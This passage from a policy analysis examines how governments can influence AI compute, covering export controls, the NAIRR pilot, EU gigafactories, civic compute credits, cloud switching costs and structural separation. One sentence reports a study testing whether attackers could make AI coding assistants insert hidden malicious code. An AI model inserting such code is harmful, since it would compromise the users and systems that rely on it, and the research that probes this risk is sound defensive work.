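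A budget the size of NSF's, $40 million, would still rent enough computing for a university department to do a lot of research, but no cloud company would change its terms to win the contract. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is very roughly $15,000 a year per H100 equivalent, so $40 million would rent about 2,700 of them for a year.

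### Sharing, switching and wearing out

Most of the time, one more email on the backbone did not affect other users. Users slowed each other down only when the network was congested. MacKie-Mason and Varian describe one such case in 1987, when people working on distant computers faced such long delays that NSFNET's routers had to give their sessions priority over file transfers.

A chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) therefore places frontier compute at the "highly rival" end of a scale, with shared knowledge at the other. Consistent with this, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, even though the world's supply had tripled the year before. The terms on which owners allocate scarce capacity thus matter more in AI than they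 did on the backbone, where the main worry was whether an owner would connect at all.

Chips lack the direct network effects that gave large backbone owners their bargaining power, although chip design has an indirect one. Customers prefer Nvidia's chips, so cloud companies have to stock them, which gives programmers a reason to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. This helps explain Nvidia's position, but it gives Microsoft no advantage over Oracle, since both can buy from Nvidia.

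The ease of switching suppliers is harder to compare. The regional networks all changed suppliers within about six months in 1994 and 1995, and the recent deals show that OpenAI and Anthropic can at least add suppliers. But both are unusually large customers, and very few companies could supply either with a million chips. A small company can choose among many more sellers but has far less bargaining power with any of them.

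Backbone equipment went out of date quickly, and AI chips do too. The chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so after three years the same money buys 2.2 times as much computing. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by year's end. A government that made a single large purchase of chips would soon have a small share of the total again. The same applies to companies. The hyperscalers have kept their lead by continuing to outspend everyone else, and it would shrink within a few years if they stopped.

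The last difference between compute and the backbone is the harm they can do. A faster backbone let people send viruses and stolen files more quickly, but it didn't give anyone a new weapon. More compute can produce a model with new abilities, some of them dangerous. That is why officials have considered using compute for safety oversight as well as competition policy.

### Why compute is easier to govern than code

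Anyone can copy data, software or a finished model at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better place for governments to intervene, because they can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI systems are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI could estimate chip ownership without any legal power to demand records, which is further evidence that these systems are hard to hide. But it is much easier to count a company's chips than to find out what they are used for. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, largely because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among DeepMind,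 cloud customers and advertising. NSF had the same difficulty enforcing its acceptable use policy.

Excludability means that a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip. American export controls, the main test of this, have had mixed results. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has fallen, but Epoch AI cites an estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers got more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. After the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, but they also gave Huawei a market with less competition.

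Officials can measure compute by adding up chips and operations, as Epoch AI does, though the caveat about peak speeds applies. A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so a government can affect nearly all advanced chips by dealing with a handful of firms. The early internet's packet switches, by contrast, came from several competing makers.

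### Cheaper training and open models

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and hardware could weaken compute controls. For example, if a training run costs $100 million today and chips keep improving by 30 percent a year, the same run will cost about $46 million in three years. If researchers also halve the computation it needs each year, which is probably a cautious assumption, the cost drops to less than $6 million. By then, a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of computation would miss models as capable as the ones it was written for.

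Something like this has already happened with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Epoch AI says a developer with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so one run needs perhaps 40,000 chips or fewer. The chips smuggled into China in 2024 might have been enough for one run if somebody had gathered them in one place.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem for excludability because somebody else has already paid for the training. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders in quality. Users still need chips to run them, but not necessarily many. OpenAI serves around a billion people with roughly half of its compute, or more than a thousand users per H100 equivalent. A company with ten thousand users might manage with a few dozen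 chips, which regulators are unlikely to notice.

The case for governing compute is therefore strongest for training the newest models and serving very large numbers of people, both of which still take hundreds of thousands of chips. It is much weaker as a way to permanently prevent someone from gaining a particular ability. Controls on compute can delay them, but the delay gets shorter as training gets cheaper. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls regularly.

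### The bargaining power that remains

Governments can't set terms for leaving a network they never funded, but companies still need things from them.

A government can bargain as a customer. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, decided to replace the government's private long-distance telephone network with a commercial service. According to Kahin and McConnell, it planned to give the whole contract to one company, although only AT&T, MCI and Sprint offered nationwide service. Sprint dropped out in 1987. The GSA then decided to split the work between two companies, Sprint came back, and in 1988 AT&T and Sprint won ten-year contracts. The law required most federal agencies to use the service, so the GSA had a lot of business to offer. Cloud companies have less reason to accept demanding terms today, because other customers are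 competing for the same chips.

Decisions about land fall mostly to local governments, which approve sites and often offer tax breaks. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, suggests that companies building data centres should set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and schools, much as cable companies had to provide public channels. Her proposal resembles Senator Inouye's bill but would be easier to apply, because chip hours are easy to measure. It would probably cost the companies more, though, because while chips are scarce they could sell every hour they gave away.

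Towns have little bargaining power because a company can usually build somewhere else. Goodman quotes the journalist Casey Newton's complaint about Meta's "secretive data center deals". Secrecy makes it harder for one town to learn what another obtained. Goodman also wants companies to disclose how much compute they control, who gets it and at what price. State or federal rules could require this everywhere, so no town would lose a project by asking.

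Electricity may give officials more leverage than land does. OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027, which will require new power connections. Utilities and their regulators can set conditions before they approve a connection, but they have much less to bargain with once the data centre is running. They would need to apply similar terms to all large users, or companies would have good grounds to complain of favouritism.

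Governments can use finance as leverage only if companies ask them for help, such as loan guarantees. Companies are more likely to ask than they were a few years ago, because AI spending now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Any conditions on that help would have to apply to the data centre itself as well as to the company using it. According to Epoch AI, investors and property developers own part of some data centres through joint ventures, and a company can also pledge a data centre as security for its debts.

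Export licences are the strongest of these powers in one respect, because the American government can block a sale outright and a chip maker can't avoid the rule by moving to another state. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20, so the terms of these sales were still open to negotiation. But export licences cover sales abroad, so they give officials no direct way to make Google or Microsoft rent chips to an American competitor on fair terms.

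## Public compute and conditions on public support, 2020–2026

A government that wants some influence over AI compute can supply computing itself or attach conditions to the support it gives companies to build it. Since 2020, American officials have supplied computing on a small scale, but they have mostly only debated the conditions.

### The National AI Research Resource

In a 2020 law, Congress told NSF to set up a task force on a shared computing service for researchers and students, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force's twelve members came from universities, government and private organisations. They started work in June 2021 and reported in January 2023. Their report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost of the NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing,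 data and other resources, and an independent operator would need $55 million to $65 million a year to manage them.

The task force wanted agencies to spend the $2.25 billion in three instalments, two years apart, on resources that would each last six years. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, three purchases of $750 million eventually provide about 85 percent more computing than one purchase of $2.25 billion, but the service is smaller for the first few years.

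NSF launched a much cheaper pilot in January 2024, after an executive order from President Biden. The pilot kept running after President Trump revoked the order, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On 1 September 2026 NSF instead announced an Operations Center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner.

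NSF is paying $35 million over five years for the center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought an operator would need. The gap is mostly because NAIRR is smaller than planned, and a smaller resource needs less management.

In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs. A month earlier, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a far larger pledge, along with the White House science adviser's admission that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

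NAIRR still has no statute of its own. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2025 to give it one. They added a section allowing private donations, which they presented as a way to avoid large new federal spending, according to CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The committee's version specifies no funding amount, so passing it would make NAIRR more secure but would not expand it.

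### How researchers get computing time

Federal agencies, companies and nonprofits contribute most of what NAIRR offers, rather than NSF buying it. The agencies provide time on machines they already pay for, and the companies and nonprofits provide computing, models, data and software. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the pilot began with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. A researcher browses a catalogue on the NAIRR website and applies for a particular resource. Pilot staff review the request, record the award and help the researcher get started. Anyone can use some datasets and models without applying.

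By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to NSF. Examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include a model, trained on more than 134 million captioned images, that identifies farm pests, and another that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to test whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code.

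NSF says many of these teams would have found their work difficult or impossible without NAIRR. That is plausible for a small university, but a count of projects can't show it. A better test would compare the publications of successful applicants with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. NSF's records of requests and awards should make that possible.

### NAIRR and a frontier training cluster

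NSF's announcements give numbers of projects, partners and students but not chips, so a comparison with industry has to be based on spending. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 comes to very roughly $15,000 a year for each H100 equivalent. At that price, the task force's $2.25 billion would have rented about 25,000 H100 equivalents for six years, if none of it had gone on data or training. Even the full plan would have paid for only about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's first large cluster, which opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips and is now rented by Anthropic.

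The actual contributions are much smaller. Nvidia, one of the best-known partners, promised $30 million in technology over two years, according to Executive Gov (2024). If all of it were computing, valued at OpenAI's price, it would provide about 1,000 H100 equivalents.

NAIRR was never meant to compete with OpenAI, and a team that studies a model's weaknesses or adapts an open model to crop diseases doesn't need 100,000 chips. But NAIRR's size limits the benefits anyone can claim for it. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for publicly run AI, argues that a reliable public option would put competitive pressure on large companies, because customers would always have a good, cheap alternative. That works only if the public service has enough capacity for the customers who switch to it. A fully funded NAIRR would have had 25,000 of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents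 running worldwide at the end of 2025, or less than 0.2 percent.

### New York and Europe

New York's Empire AI is closer to an ordinary public computing facility. The state and private donors fund it, and a consortium of universities and research institutes runs its shared equipment at the University at Buffalo. Goodman describes it as mostly for research. The consortium decides who uses its chips, whereas NSF can allocate donated chips only for as long as the donor agrees.

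The European Union has gone further. Its AI factories are built around supercomputers that an EU body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, buys together with the host countries. Both start-ups and researchers can apply for time on them. The planned "gigafactories" are much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each, according to the European Commission. When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion each, Xinhua reported. Seven such sites would be big enough to train large models, but together they would have fewer chips than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and therefore less computing power unless the new chips were several times as fast.

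| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | What the public body controls |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Agencies, universities and companies | Rules for applicants and the choice of operator |
| Empire AI | A research consortium | The state's terms for its money |
| EU AI factories | Public bodies, mostly | Purchases, and who gets the public share of time |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Public and private investors together | Whatever the funding agreements reserve |
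| Goodman's civic compute credits (proposed) | The company that builds the data centre | A fixed share of computing time |

Governments generally have to pay for control over computing capacity. Private investors in the gigafactories will expect to sell most of the capacity, but European officials can still settle the terms. NSF could have done the same in 1987, but it chose Merit's bid without saying who could later sell commercial access to the backbone.

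### Four contract terms

NSF has improved its procedure since it let a company, ANS, sell commercial access to NSFNET without announcing the decision. It published the terms for the Operations Center in September 2025, took proposals until February 2026 and chose one. It also prohibited bidders from offering to share the costs. In 1987 such offers had made Merit's bid the cheapest, and they later gave ANS a reason to ask for privileges in return.

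The center's role is narrower than Merit's was. NSF's terms bar it from using the award to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions among suppliers, so it can't sell commercial service on subsidised equipment, as ANS did. Some interests still overlap, because the Texas center also leads a large NSF-funded computing facility that will serve NAIRR users. The Operations Center will run the website that advises researchers on which resource suits them, and within two years it may also take over the review of applications. NSF should probably require someone outside both centers to check that the advice and reviews don't favour their own machines.

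The rules on who may sell services built on the resource are less settled. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would let small businesses with federal funding use NAIRR, and it has no equivalent of the old acceptable use policy to stop them from selling what they make. That is reasonable, because the old policy mainly frustrated people who wanted to offer useful services. NSF could charge users, but only under a fee schedule that includes a free tier and keeps research as NAIRR's main purpose. The bill doesn't address suppliers, so a company could donate a year of computing to a laboratory and then charge it full price for the second.

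That matters most when the funding ends. NSF will review the center after two years and may renew the award for another five if it has the money. The bill would require plans for retiring resources that are no longer available, but it would not oblige a donor to keep a project running until it finishes. The handover terms in NSF's 1993 agreement with Network Solutions are a good model. A NAIRR supplier could promise to finish projects it has accepted and to let researchers take their data and models elsewhere at no charge. The committee added an amendment on making NAIRR's resources work together, which would make the second promise easier to keep.

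Suppliers compete for only part of the work. The task force wanted agencies to choose suppliers through open funding competitions. Agencies can still do that for machines they pay for, but when companies donate, NSF takes what they offer.

Publication is the easiest term to get right, but the bill's requirements are incomplete. The operator would publish annual reports, and the pilot already lists its awards, the lead researchers and summaries of their projects. But the bill would require NSF to report only "categories" of sources for the resources, so readers could learn that cloud companies had contributed without learning which ones, how much or on what conditions. NSF could publish each agreement when it signs it, as it should have done with its letter of September 1990.

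### Do donated credits favour the donor?

Donated computing raises the same question as IBM's routers for NSFNET did, which is how to value a gift. Suppose a cloud company sells an hour on a chip for $4 and spends $1 on electricity and upkeep. If the chip would otherwise be idle, donating an hour costs the company $1, but it can report a $4 gift. If paying customers are waiting, the donation costs $4 because the company gives up a sale. NSF could avoid the problem by reporting donations in chip-hours and chip type instead of dollars.

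Public money also helps researchers use donors' products. *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant* (Smith, 2024) reports that in December 2024 NSF gave the San Diego center a grant to support research groups using Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Without that support, the donated computing might have gone unused. Still, a student who spends two years writing software for one company's system is more likely to buy from that company later.

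These arrangements differ from that of ANS, which had access its competitors could not buy. NAIRR has over 25 private partners, including competitors such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and a university that accepts an Nvidia donation can still rent compute from any provider. The sums are also trivial to the donors.

The greater risk is to independent research. One of NAIRR's goals is to advance AI security and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, so some of its users will be looking for faults in the donors' products. NSF's terms describe the companies' technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation" of what they contribute. A researcher who exposes faults in a company's product might reasonably wonder whether doing so will hurt their next application. NSF could address this by giving donors no say in which projects are chosen, and by keeping enough publicly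 funded machines for work that no donor would want to support.

### Federal backing and the railroads

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI data centres. After criticism online, she said she had meant that the private sector and government should each play their part. *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (Brookings, 2025), by former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler, compared the idea to federal support for the transcontinental railroad.

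The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave railroad companies alternating one-mile sections of land along their routes. The government also lent them money for thirty years at low interest, and the companies borrowed more from private investors against the same assets. In return, the government got special low rates for its own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with only one railroad got no such protection. Wheeler writes that they might pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short trip as others paid for a longer one on a route with competition. Congress did not prohibit unreasonable discrimination until 1887.

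The comparison is useful mainly as a lesson in bargaining. The government used its leverage to serve its own interests as a customer and neglected everyone else's. NSF's conditions for ANS had the same flaw.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre, and a federal guarantee cuts its interest rate from 8 to 6 percent. The company saves $200 million a year. If the company has a 1 percent chance of defaulting each year, and the government would lose half the loan in a default, the guarantee costs taxpayers an average of $50 million a year. Officials could therefore ask for anything worth between $50 million and $200 million a year, and both sides would still gain. At OpenAI's price, computing worth $100 million a year would be nearly 7,000 H100 equivalents, several times Nvidia's pledge to NAIRR. They would have to ask before signing, because afterwards the company would have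 no reason to agree.

Wheeler wants open access on fair terms rather than a fixed quantity. His case is weaker here, because he counts computing capacity among the things people can share without using them up. People can share an algorithm this way, but not a busy chip. A duty to provide access to a full data centre would need a rule about who waits, and the railroad comparison doesn't include one.

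### Land, power and civic compute credits

Goodman's civic compute credits, modelled on public cable channels, would attach a condition to data centre construction, whether or not the company borrowed from the government. A town that obtained 1 percent of a data centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have 1,000 of them, worth about $15 million a year. A town of 20,000 people has no obvious use for that much computing and probably no staff who could manage it.

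Two changes would make the idea more practical. The condition should require a percentage of capacity rather than a number of chips, so the public share grows when the company replaces its equipment. Towns should also be able to pool their credits or pass them to a state university or NAIRR, which already have staff to review applications and train users. Schools would have lacked similar support in using the free lines in Senator Inouye's bill.

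In the same article, Goodman asks for public compute that no company controls, and credits would not provide that. The company would still own the building and schedule the work, and it could shut off a user. An independent body would have to enforce the town's rights, because a small town might be reluctant to sue its largest taxpayer.

On electricity, Congress has been concerned with bills more than with access to computing. On 16 September 2026 the House passed a measure that would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of new power, but not to adopt that standard, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast. The standard would protect households from higher bills but would not give schools or competing AI companies any computing.

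### The case against public compute

Glenn Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* makes the most detailed objections. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and used to be a government contractor. His critique responds to a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report, which proposed that the government build its own AI systems, from data centres to applications, and regulate the private AI industry much like a utility.

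Lockwood thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle. The government can't match what AI companies pay, and he doubts that slow, bureaucratic workplaces would appeal to ambitious people even if it could. He also thinks duplicating the industry's data centres and models would cost too much. He prefers the method NSF and the Department of Energy already use, in which universities and contractors run large computers for the government. He asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget, since leaving its chips idle would lose a great deal of money.

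These are strong arguments against a complete public copy of the AI industry. They are much weaker against NAIRR, which follows the method Lockwood prefers. Universities run it, the Operations Center owns none of the research machines, and companies supply some of the equipment. His staffing objection still applies in part, because $7 million a year would pay for perhaps 35 people at $200,000 each to serve the whole country.

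The budget objection applies to any public service, but a contract that funds a year's operation in advance can reduce the risk. Relying on donors isn't obviously safer, because a company can stop giving when chips become scarce, which is also when researchers can least afford to rent their own.

The Public AI Network's best reply to Lockwood is that regulation lets the public slow AI development but not direct it, so a society that wants AI for neglected problems has to build some of it. Lockwood answers that companies also profit when people are healthy and well fed. That is true in general, but it doesn't give any particular company a reason to pay for a pest-identification model for small farms. Public money has usually been most useful for work like this, which a modest service can support.

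Safety research is harder to support with public compute. The Vanderbilt report proposed that public employees build and test frontier models, but Lockwood calls competing with the largest companies this way "not tractable". Judging by the numbers above, he is right about the United States, where even the full NAIRR plan would not have paid for one frontier cluster. He recommends that officials work with the companies instead. But a company can end a voluntary partnership if it dislikes the results, so officials who want to test the newest models regularly will need a right of access to them, which public compute can't provide.

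## Access, switching and separation rules for cloud and AI firms, 2023–2026

Governments that can't match the hyperscalers' spending on chips can still regulate the terms on which hyperscalers sell computing. American lawmakers have long regulated other industries this way. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railroads, telephone companies, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses among the businesses regulated as utilities. Other businesses depended on their services, and competition was weak for reasons such as network effects, the cost of changing suppliers, or one or a few companies being able to serve everyone most efficiently.

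Cloud computing has most of these features. But Sitaraman writes that lawmakers applied the test by analogy and never mechanically, and it is so broad that even blacksmiths could pass it. Which AI companies Congress should regulate depends instead on how much power they have over their customers and how they have used it.

Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group that has published some of the most detailed proposals for regulating AI. These proposals include a duty to treat customers equally, rules that make it easier to change suppliers, and structural separation.

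### Market shares in clouds and models

| Market | Largest three companies | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue worldwide, as reported in 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 62% |
| Business spending on access to AI models, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 88% |
| Traffic on large US backbones, 2000 | UUNET 37%, Sprint 16%, the next at most 11% | At most 64% |

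The cloud figures come from *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025), which rounds the total up to two-thirds. By these figures, the cloud market is about as concentrated as the backbone market was when WorldCom tried to buy Sprint. Other industries are similarly concentrated. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts the combined market share of the top three American airlines at 63 percent and that of the top three broadband companies at 68 percent.

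The market for models is more concentrated than the cloud market. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the three model developers alone contribute 2,770 points, compared with 1,410 for the three cloud companies. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) takes the market shares from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so the exact ranking should be treated with some caution.

### A duty to serve competitors

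Model developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send a question to the model and receive the answer. Many developers also sell applications that compete with their customers' products. Telephone companies were in the same position when they sold both lines and data processing, so Computer II is a closer precedent than the peering disputes, which were between companies selling the same service.

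Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to prohibit unreasonable discrimination among similar customers in access, price, speed and quality. A developer's own applications would count as customers. The developer could still refuse service to criminals and charge more for faster service if it offered the same terms to others. Ramzanali and Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, made the case again in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026).

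The main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In April 2025 Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the startup's API access. An Anthropic spokesperson cited the need to save capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code.

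Windsurf lost some users. The OpenAI deal later collapsed for other reasons, and by November 2025 Windsurf's customers could choose from more than 20 models, with one based on Claude as the default. The case shows that a model developer can hurt a dependent company at very short notice, but it is weaker evidence that developers can shut such companies out of the market for long. A required notice period of, say, six months would have prevented much of the harm and would be far easier to enforce than a general ban on discrimination.

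Equal access to chips is harder to define. According to Ramzanali, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust regulator, found that one hyperscaler had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a partner, a large AI developer. An equal-access rule would prohibit that, but it would also need criteria for who gets the chips.

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 free chips, and its partner and a startup each want 800. An equal split gives each 500. If the company divides the chips in proportion to orders, both customers have a reason to ask for more than they need. American oil pipelines, which are common carriers, have the same problem when they are full. Many allot space mainly by each shipper's past volumes, which favours established shippers. A similar rule for chips would favour OpenAI and Anthropic.

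Lockwood, responding to an earlier Vanderbilt proposal, asks whether neutrality would mean giving everyone the prices the government negotiates. It wouldn't under Ramzanali and Rajan's version, which compares only "similarly situated" customers. No startup is similarly situated to a company that rents a million chips, so the rule would protect startups from being treated worse than one another but leave the largest customers' discounts mostly untouched.

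### Leaving a cloud

Rival clouds, unlike internet backbones, can serve their customers without connecting to each other. Cloud customers are more vulnerable when they want to leave, so the 1999 domain name reforms, which let customers change registrars and keep their names, are a better guide here than interconnection rules.

A company that switches cloud providers has to retrain its staff, rewrite software that uses the old provider's special features, and reconnect other companies' products. It may also have to pay an "egress fee" to move its data out. Ramzanali calls these fees excessive and notes that hyperscalers charge no equivalent fee for bringing data in.

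The price of internet transit supports that complaint. A line running at one megabit per second for a month carries about 324 gigabytes. At the 2026 wholesale price of $0.08, that comes to 0.025 cents a gigabyte, or 0.1 cents if the line is only a quarter full. Amazon's list price for very large transfers has long been about 5 cents a gigabyte, roughly fifty times the higher figure. A cloud company also pays for its own internal network, but those costs would have to be very high to explain the difference.

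Even so, the fee is usually a small part of the cost of switching. Suppose a company stores 2 million gigabytes and pays its cloud provider $2.4 million a year. A competitor offers the same service for 20 percent less, saving the company $480,000 a year. Ten engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, need six months to make the move, and the company pays for both clouds for three of those months.

| Cost of switching | With a 5-cent fee | With no fee | With the fee, but standards that halve the work |
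|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Engineering | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Paying for both clouds | $480,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | $1,580,000 | $1,480,000 | $840,000 |
| Years of savings needed to cover it | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Banning the fee shortens the time needed to recover switching costs by about ten weeks, while common standards cut it almost in half. A discount could matter more than either. If the current provider offers 15 percent off in return for a long commitment, switching saves only $120,000 a year, and the company needs more than twelve years to recover its costs even without a fee. Ramzanali found that hyperscalers offer such discounts privately, along with free credits for startups, so customers struggle to compare prices.

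Transfer fees matter more to a company that uses two clouds at once, for instance by storing data with Amazon and renting chips from CoreWeave. Moving 500,000 gigabytes a month at 5 cents per gigabyte costs $300,000 a year. But the fee is trivial for the developer of a large language model. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, take up only 60,000 gigabytes, which would cost $3,000 to move. Such a developer has trouble leaving a supplier because its software is written for a particular chip and few other places have enough chips.

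### European and British rules on switching

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a customer leave a cloud provider on two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. Providers may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. Providers of basic computing must help customers get comparable results from the new service, and others must offer open interfaces.

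The Act only partly solves two of the problems in the example. Providers may still impose penalties for ending a contract early, so a long commitment can deter a customer from leaving. They may also keep charging for transfers when a customer uses two clouds at once, though only at cost. In the CoreWeave example, a cost of 0.1 cents a gigabyte would reduce the yearly charge from $300,000 to $6,000. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, wants the EU to ban egress fees outright in a later law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, and to require standard data formats.

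Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. Its inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year. The group concluded that technical barriers and egress fees were harming competition, although a low switching rate can also mean that customers are satisfied. It also objected to the terms on which Microsoft licensed its software for use on other clouds. The group recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over digital markets against both companies, but ordered no changes itself.

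The EU has a similar power under its Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on companies it designates as gatekeepers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should qualify, and aimed to finish them within about a year. Manganelli reported in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (2026) that no hyperscaler had been designated. Manganelli thinks the law fits cloud companies poorly because it was designed for platforms that stand between businesses and the public. Its usual threshold includes 45 million monthly users in the EU, but a cloud company may sell to a bank that serves the public, so it is unclear whose users to count.

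Manganelli objects to the test, not the duties. The Data Act avoids the problem by applying to cloud providers of any size. Ramzanali would do the same in the United States, arguing that few small businesses sell cloud computing. This would simplify the law, but Amazon can spread the cost of new interfaces over far more customers than a newcomer can. Congress could exempt newcomers from the technical duties without weakening the rules for the companies with most of the market.

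### Separating chips, clouds and models

Structural separation would remove the conflict of interest instead of policing it. Congress used it in 1906 to keep railroads out of coal mining, because a railroad that owned mines could refuse to carry its competitors' coal. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes making the dominant technology companies sell their cloud businesses. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* calls for separating the layers of the AI supply chain.

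Separating every layer would affect Google most, since it works in all of them. It would also affect some companies that seem to be challengers. Nvidia designs chips and also rents out computing power, and OpenAI has invested in Stargate, a joint venture that builds data centres for it.

Lockwood doubts the railroad comparison because railroads and coal were each useful to many other industries, while an AI data centre is useless without chips. But this makes the layers more dependent on one another, which is the source of the conflict. Lockwood argues more persuasively that integration can be a weakness, as it was for Intel when it fell behind Nvidia, which designs chips but outsources their manufacturing. Customers gain little from a forced separation if integrated companies are losing anyway.

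The American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* argues that the current market structure lowers costs, and favours using existing antitrust law against specific bad practices. Some of those savings are surely real, since a cloud company that designs its own chips avoids paying another designer's profit margin, and one that already runs a search engine or an online shop can use the same data centres for its cloud business. Any separation would have to produce enough new competition to make up for the lost savings.

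A separation rule could also reduce the computing power available to cloud customers. Ramzanali's proposals exempt companies that run computers only for their own use, on the grounds that regulating every private data centre would be impractical. If Google had to choose between selling cloud services and developing models, it might close its cloud business and keep the chips. Its cloud customers, including Anthropic, would then lose the half of Google's AI computing power that they now use. To prevent this, Congress would have to require Google to sell the cloud business to an independent owner, and probably guarantee existing customers their capacity during the transfer.

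Such a sale might be easier than MCI's sale of its internet business in 1998. Amazon and Google already report their cloud revenue separately, and each cloud business has its own chief executive. The buildings, networks and engineers are harder to divide. A less drastic option, modeled on Computer II, would make the cloud business a separate subsidiary that charges its parent's AI developers the same published prices as everyone else. The FCC's experience suggests that regulators would need good accounts to enforce this, since a parent company loses little by overpaying its own subsidiary.

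That last problem also explains why separation is more useful in AI than it was on the early internet. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* points out that the internet companies and infrastructure providers of the 1990s were largely in separate industries. There were exceptions, such as America Online's ownership of ANS, but websites rarely had to buy transit from a direct competitor, whereas AI developers often rent chips from one.

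### Reviewing partnerships

The hyperscalers have tied themselves to AI developers mostly through investments and contracts, which are harder for merger authorities to challenge than takeovers. By mid-2025, according to Ramzanali, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic. Google had put at least $2 billion into Anthropic and owned about 14 percent of it.

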